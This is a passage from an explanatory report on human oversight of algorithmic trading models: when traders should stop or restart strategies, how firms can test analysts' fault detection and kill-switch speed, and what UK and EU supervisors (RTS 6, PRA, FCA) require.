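Experimental results on algorithm aversion vary. In the lemonade-stand game described earlier, Ben David and colleagues found no aversion at the start. Initial adoption was 57.7 per cent for an algorithm's unexplained advice and 56 per cent for a human adviser's. By day 7 the algorithm was 16.3 percentage points ahead. After one bad recommendation, adoption was 54 per cent for the algorithm and 56 per cent for the human, so a single failure had eliminated the algorithm's lead. The participants came from an online platform and may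 have been unusually comfortable with technology. Still, the results suggest that traders will be most tempted to override a model just after a loss, even though good models regularly make losses.

Traders may also intervene to protect their reputations. A trader who never does so may worry that her employer will question whether she is needed. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which less skilled workers sometimes override an algorithm they would do better to follow, because following it would reveal their lack of skill.

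People also have trading habits that a model may not share, such as the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners too early and keep losers too long. *Human vs. Machine* finds that this effect worsens human traders' already poor performance. A trader with this habit may be especially likely to stop a model that is about to sell at a loss.

Published field data on overrides at funds and trading desks is hard to find, probably because firms have little reason to release it. The nearest evidence is a study of mutual funds by António Freitas Miguel and Yihao Cheng. According to Oninvest, it found no lasting advantage for funds run by programs over funds run by people.

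*Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, reports an experiment in which students could trade by hand and through simple robots. Across 13 sessions with robots, the students who used them earned no more on average, but those who also traded by hand earned more. This is weak evidence for overriding, since more skilful students may have chosen to do both. In some sessions, students could not halt a robot.

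Even strong evidence that overrides lose money on average would be of little use in judging their value during rare faults. Suppose a firm stops strategies 100 times, and 90 of the stops are mistakes. At $50,000 each, the mistakes cost $4.5 million, but the other ten stops together save $10 million. A study of ordinary weeks would record the cost of the mistakes and might miss the savings. If only one stop in 20 is right, a sample of 40 stops has a 13 per cent chance of containing no real fault.

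A trader may stop a strategy because she disagrees with the model's forecast or because she sees that the model has received bad data, such as an article with two dates. Disagreeing with the forecast requires her to be better at forecasting than the model, and the research gives her good reason to doubt that she is. She only has to recognise bad data. A firm can ask for the reason each time, run the stopped strategy in simulation, and compare the simulated earnings with its real ones. After a year or two, it will have a rough idea of its C and of how often each kind of stop is right.

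*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites research indicating that people can be more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. A firm might therefore let traders reduce an order by up to 10 per cent without giving a reason. Traders might then be less inclined to switch the model off, and the cap would limit the cost of a bad hunch.

### Authority to stop without permission

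If a fault loses $1,000 a second, the firm loses $60,000 during a one-minute call to a manager, which is more than a mistaken stop would cost. Anyone who watches a strategy should therefore be able to pause it first and report the pause afterwards. The firm can reserve stronger interventions for named people, since closing out a large position by mistake may cost far more than a pause.

The UK text of RTS 6 requires clear lines of accountability and procedures that let staff seek and carry out instructions in time. Compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms.

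Firms do not always make this authority clear. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that some had not properly defined who owned their trading controls, and that some lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them. An analyst who has to look up whether she may stop an algorithm can lose more time than a better screen would save.

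These provisions of RTS 6 do not protect someone who stops a sound strategy by mistake, so the firm must protect them. It is obvious who made a mistaken stop, whereas several people usually share responsibility for a late one. If an analyst minds being blamed for a dollar lost through a mistaken stop five times as much as failing to prevent a dollar of loss, her own threshold for stopping in the first example is 20 per cent instead of 5.

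The firm can bring the two thresholds closer together by charging the cost of mistaken stops to a central account and leaving those stops out of appraisals. It should judge each stop on what the analyst could have known at the time. This protection needs limits, since a trader might stop a strategy in December to protect a bonus she has already earned. But at a threshold of 5 per cent the firm should expect many mistaken stops, and a year without any probably means that people are hesitating too long.

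Min and Borch describe a firm that stopped trading without any sign of a fault. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital, a London firm, used to monitor its US trading. Its strategy ran on a server near the exchange in Illinois and could keep trading. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool from the exchange, judged it inadequate and used the kill switch. This was a sound decision, because a fault that nobody can see may run for hours, which makes L very large even if p is small.

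Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to react, even though it had an automatic alert, a written procedure and a person in charge. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Even so, the delay is a reason to let software pause a strategy automatically if monitoring fails.

If the analyst has not found the cause within, say, two minutes of pausing trading, the system should phone the risk officer, and then a named deputy if the officer does not answer. Email is a poor substitute. At Citigroup, the monitoring team's email went unanswered for four hours. One person should control the stop while another looks for the cause. Nobody should change the code of a system that is still trading. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change to a live system beforehand, and its wording makes no exception for emergency repairs.

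### Conditions for restarting

After a pause, the trader has a financial interest in restarting quickly, so someone in independent risk should approve the restart. A reasonable set of conditions would be:

- the firm's positions and open orders match the records of its exchanges and brokers, and its hedges are in place;
- engineers can reproduce the fault in a replay, and it disappears when they apply the fix;
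- a second person has confirmed that every server runs the corrected version;
- every limit is back at its approved value;
- the first orders are small, and a named person watches them.

Small first orders matter when trading restarts because the market may have moved a long way during the pause. The strategy's holdings will then be far from its target, and it may trade to close the whole gap at once. The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms in slow phases and examined small pilot trades closely. The same method would suit a restart. Tyler Capital waited about twelve hours for its network to return, checked its systems, reconciled all its orders with particular care and ran a backup network for another twelve hours.

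If nobody finds the cause, the firm can apply the decision rule again, using the probability that the fault is still there. If the fault could cost $1 million and another idle day costs $50,000, the firm should restart only if that probability is below about 5 per cent. Trading at a tenth of the usual size does not change this threshold, because it cuts both the possible loss and the profit to a tenth, but it lets the firm find out whether the fault has gone while risking less money.

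Whoever reviews a restart should also check which other systems have the same weakness. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, and its router failed ten months later.

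## Testing whether analysts can detect faults and stop them in time

Before relying on its explanations, a firm should test separately whether they point to the real fault, whether analysts act on them correctly, and whether the stop then works. In the brewer example, the Shapley values were faithful to the model but would still have led the analyst to check the price feed first. An analyst can also find a fault immediately, then use a kill switch that fails to cancel half the open orders.

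Suppose the explanation points to the fault in 90 per cent of cases, analysts find the fault in 70 per cent of those, and the stop works in time for 95 per cent of the faults they find. If analysts never find a fault without a correct explanation, the firm stops about 60 per cent of its faults in time (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95). A stop that always worked in time would raise this only to 63 per cent, while raising the share analysts find from 70 to 90 per cent would raise it to 77 per cent.

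### Planting a fault in the model

An engineer needs a model with a known fault to test whether an explanation is faithful. She can copy the brewer model and add a hidden rule that makes the copy forecast a further fall of 6 basis points if the latest trade took place on venue B. The original model ignores the venue. She then runs both models on 1,000 recorded decisions and produces the explanations that an analyst would see.

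She can work out the correct attribution in advance. If 10 per cent of the baseline cases come from venue B, the rule adds 0.6 basis points to the average forecast fall, so the explanation for a decision based on a venue B trade should attribute 5.4 basis points to the venue. If the rule applied only when the price was falling, venue and momentum would share its effect, as news and momentum did for the stale article. She should write down the expected figure before running the test, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that a vague explanation was close enough.

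The explanations of the original model should give the venue nothing. Without this check, a method that blamed the venue every time would pass.

The engineer can then repeat the test with rules worth 3, 1 and 0.3 basis points. An approximation that is typically off by 0.3 basis points will probably miss the smallest rule. The firm learns from these tests how large a fault must be before an analyst can expect to see it, which is more useful than a simple pass.

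A hidden rule is easier to find than most real faults, because it affects one input and the engineer knows exactly how. She should also train a copy of the model on faulty data, for instance with the closing price leaked into one input. She then knows which input the explanation should identify, but not its exact attribution. Both tests have to include the analyst's screen, because an attribution of 5.4 for the venue doesn't help if the screen shows only the three largest groups of inputs and puts the venue under "other".

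### A replay trial with analysts

In a replay trial, analysts watch prices, positions and alerts from recorded market days at their original speed, and orders go to a simulator. Engineers plant faults on only some of the days. For each alert, software randomly decides whether the analyst sees an explanation.

The details affect the result:

- Someone who did not design the screen should choose the faults, or they will tend to be the ones the screen was built to show. The PRA (2018), in its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, expects a competent team that did not develop an algorithm's code to test it, and the same reasoning applies here.
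- Each fault should appear with an explanation for half the analysts and without one for the other half. No analyst should see the same day twice.
- The fault-free days should include turbulent ones, and some on which the explanation names a plausible but wrong cause.
- Some alerts should carry a placebo explanation, as in the fraud study described earlier.
- Analysts should read the previous week's news before each day, because nobody will remember the brewer's recall six months later.
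- Analysts should be able to consult a risk officer, and the call should take time. In the fraud study, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior colleague always got a referred case right, but added ten minutes to the decision.

The firm should score detection, time to action and mistaken stops together, because each can mislead alone. An analyst who stops every strategy will catch every fault, but will also stop sound strategies by mistake. Average time to action can mislead because it leaves out missed faults. Suppose analysts without explanations find ten easy faults in 60 seconds each. With explanations, they find the same ten in 50 seconds each, along with four harder faults that take 200 seconds each. Their average time rises from 60 seconds to 93, even though they did better on every fault. A safer measure is the share of all faults that analysts stop within the response-time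 budget, with a missed fault counted as a failure.

Mistaken stops matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose explanations raise detection from 50 to 70 per cent, but also raise the share of sound strategies that analysts stop from 5 to 20 per cent. As in the earlier decision rule, a missed fault costs $1 million and a mistaken stop costs $50,000:

| Share of alerts that are real | Average cost per alert without explanations | Average cost per alert with explanations |
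|---|---|---|
| 10% | $52,250 | $39,000 |
| 1% | $7,475 | $12,900 |

The explanations save money only if more than about 3.6 per cent of alerts are real. A firm therefore has to recalculate the trial's results using the share of real alerts among those its own analysts receive. The recalculated results are still approximate, because analysts who see fewer faults will probably stop fewer strategies.

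### How many faults the trial needs

Suppose analysts find 14 of 20 planted faults with explanations and 10 of 20 without, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the results are independent, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.15

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about −10 to +50 points. The trial therefore does not show whether the explanations are slightly harmful or extremely useful.

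If the true gain is 20 points, a trial this small has about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant result. Only an observed difference of about 30 points or more would be significant, so a significant result would overstate the gain. A vendor that runs several small trials and publishes the one with a significant result will therefore report too large a benefit.

A common target is 80 per cent power, which means a four in five chance of detecting a gain that really exists. The number of faults needed in each group is then

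n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. Detecting a true gain of 10 percentage points, from 50 to 60 per cent, would require about 385 faults in each group.

With 90 faults in each group and one real fault in ten alerts, the trial needs 1,800 alerts. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 60 hours, or five hours for each of 12 analysts. Matching the earlier example, in which one alert in 2,300 was real, would take 13,800 hours. A firm therefore has to run the trial with a fault rate well above the one in practice, but it can avoid making half the alerts real to save time.

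### Using the same analysts again and again

The calculation assumes that every result is independent, but 12 analysts who share 180 faults judge 15 each. If six of them always see explanations and the other six never do, the trial partly measures which six are better analysts. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of results by

1 + (m − 1) × r

If each analyst is tested on m faults and results from the same analyst have correlation r, the effective number of independent results is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With m at 15 and r at 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, so 90 results carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

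Showing each analyst both kinds of alert largely removes the problem, since each analyst is then compared with herself. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they randomised the purchases instead of the people. But analysts learn during the trial. Once an explanation has revealed one stale article, an analyst may check the dates on every later alert, with or without an explanation, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. Varying the faults helps, and so does comparing results from the first hour with those from the last. A large trial also uses up its supply of faults, because a fault that analysts have already discussed with each other is no longer much of a test.

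Analysts in a trial also know that faults have been planted, so they are likely to look harder than they normally would. To measure this effect, a firm can occasionally add a simulated strategy with a planted fault to the real ones on analysts' screens, without telling them when. The simulated strategy's stop button should work normally but affect only the simulator. If analysts find 80 per cent of faults in announced trials and 50 per cent in surprise ones, the firm should assume they will find 50 per cent in everyday work.

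One surprise test a week gives only about 50 results a year, so a detection rate of 50 per cent would still be uncertain by 14 percentage points in either direction. The analyst may also treat a real fault as a drill, because with two real incidents a month and one test a week, about two-thirds of the faults she sees will be tests. The firm should require her to respond identically to both, tell her whether a fault was a test as soon as she has acted, and avoid testing while markets are turbulent.

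### Testing the stop

A kill-switch drill should time each step, because a button can respond instantly while orders remain at the exchange. The PRA expects firms to assess periodically whether their kill switches work as intended, and how quickly. The earlier response-time budget allowed the monitor 10 seconds to act. Suppose a drill finds that she takes 4 seconds to press the right button, the gateway takes 2 to block new orders, and the slowest exchange takes another 30 to confirm cancellations. Acting then takes 36 seconds instead of 10, which cuts the spare time from 100 seconds to 74. Losses should at least slow once the gateway has blocked new orders.

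The drill should include orders that fill while the cancellation is on its way. Suppose the brewer strategy has 40 child orders of 500 shares at the exchange when the monitor presses the switch. The exchange cancels 37, two fill completely, and one fills for 200 shares before the exchange cancels the other 300. The strategy has sold 1,200 more shares. If the software counts an order as cancelled once it has sent the request, it will miss all 1,200. If it leaves out fills on orders that end up cancelled, it will miss 200. A drill passes only if the final position in the firm's records matches the fills in the exchange's records.

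A failed connection is harder to deal with. If the line drops just after the firm sends its cancellations, the firm can't tell from its own records whether the exchange received them. Until someone confirms by another route, the firm should treat the orders as live and allow for the possibility that they fill. Engineers can simulate both a lost cancellation and a lost confirmation by blocking messages in one direction at a time, and should time how long it takes to confirm the orders' status by phoning the exchange.

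The person with authority may also be away. In the FCA's UK text, Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to plan for the absence of staff as well as systems, and to test those plans every year. The text also extends the test of emergency contacts to hours when the market is closed. A firm could run a drill at a random time, including on public holidays, and tell the named person not to answer. If each of two people is reachable within a minute 90 per cent of the time, at least one should be reachable that quickly 99 per cent of the time, but only if their absences are independent, which they aren't if both attend the same weekly meeting.

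Firms usually have to run drills outside live trading so that the drills can't do damage. The PRA expects firms to document material differences between the test system and the live one. For example, the stop button in the test system might connect to every exchange, while the live button omits an exchange the firm joined last month. A small live check, arranged with that exchange, would reveal the omission.

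Ten successful drills in a row are weak evidence that a switch is reliable. A switch that fails 26 per cent of the time would still pass all ten about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 successes in a row. Software can run that many drills in a few nights, but a risk officer who is phoned 59 times will start to answer differently.

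### What supervisors require

European rules require an annual check of the whole system. Under Article 9 of RTS 6, as worded in the FCA's UK text, the risk function, with help from technical staff, writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance. If the firm has an internal audit function, it audits the report. Senior management must approve the report, and the firm must correct any deficiencies found.

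As part of this assessment, Article 10 requires stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. ESMA accepts that doubled trading volume is harder to simulate than doubled message numbers, because the test has to run from order creation to post-trade processing, and it asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

Article 10 also requires the firm's procedures and controls, including real-time monitoring, to withstand market stress. Monitoring depends on people, so a firm could reasonably also test what its monitors do when alerts double. But the two tests the article specifies concern only volume. A firm can pass them with software that processes 60 million messages, even if that software sends 400 alerts to someone who can investigate only ten.

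RTS 6 does not mention AI, but in its 2026 briefing ESMA asks national supervisors to assess how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessment. The self-assessment should state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6. Supervisors are therefore likely to question a firm that uses a neural network but leaves it out of the report.

The PRA's statement goes further, requiring each function, including risk, to approve the design and results of tests on the automated controls relevant to it. The kill-switch procedure must also set out the factors to consider when deciding whether to stop or restart. The description of each strategy must be comprehensible to the people who oversee it, but the PRA does not ask firms to test whether those people understand it.

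### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review gives some idea of how well firms do this. It examined the self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents of ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that self-assessments had improved since the previous review in 2018. Some firms had outside auditors check theirs, while others left out whole subjects, such as compliance training.

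Simulation testing varied widely among firms. The better firms tested against periods of market stress and quickly added new periods as they occurred. Others considered too narrow a range of conditions or had no written testing policy. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. At some firms, staff considered market abuse mainly after trades had happened, although they could have tested for it beforehand.

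The FCA also found that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how algorithms traded. At some firms, a few people had to handle a large number of market abuse alerts. The regulator gave every firm individual feedback. It required attestations, or formal assurances of progress, from two of the ten firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

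None of this measures how often analysts detect faults. Neither the RTS 6 articles on validation, stress testing and monitoring, nor the PRA's statement, nor ESMA's guidance on self-assessment calls for such a measure, and the FCA's published findings report none. In the closest practice described in the review, some firms re-examined a random sample of closed market abuse alerts. If analysts have wrongly closed 2 per cent of alerts, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these errors, provided the second reviewer recognises it. But the sample cannot reveal faults that never raised an alert.

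On 3 November 2026, Jakubowski reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had found failures at wholesale banks that led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions. Two weeks earlier, the FCA had published examples of good AI practice, including trained oversight functions and "meaningful human oversight", according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. A firm could support a claim to meaningful oversight by adding three figures to its annual validation report: the share of planted faults that analysts stopped within the time allowed, the share of sound strategies they stopped by mistake, and the slowest confirmed kill-switch time.
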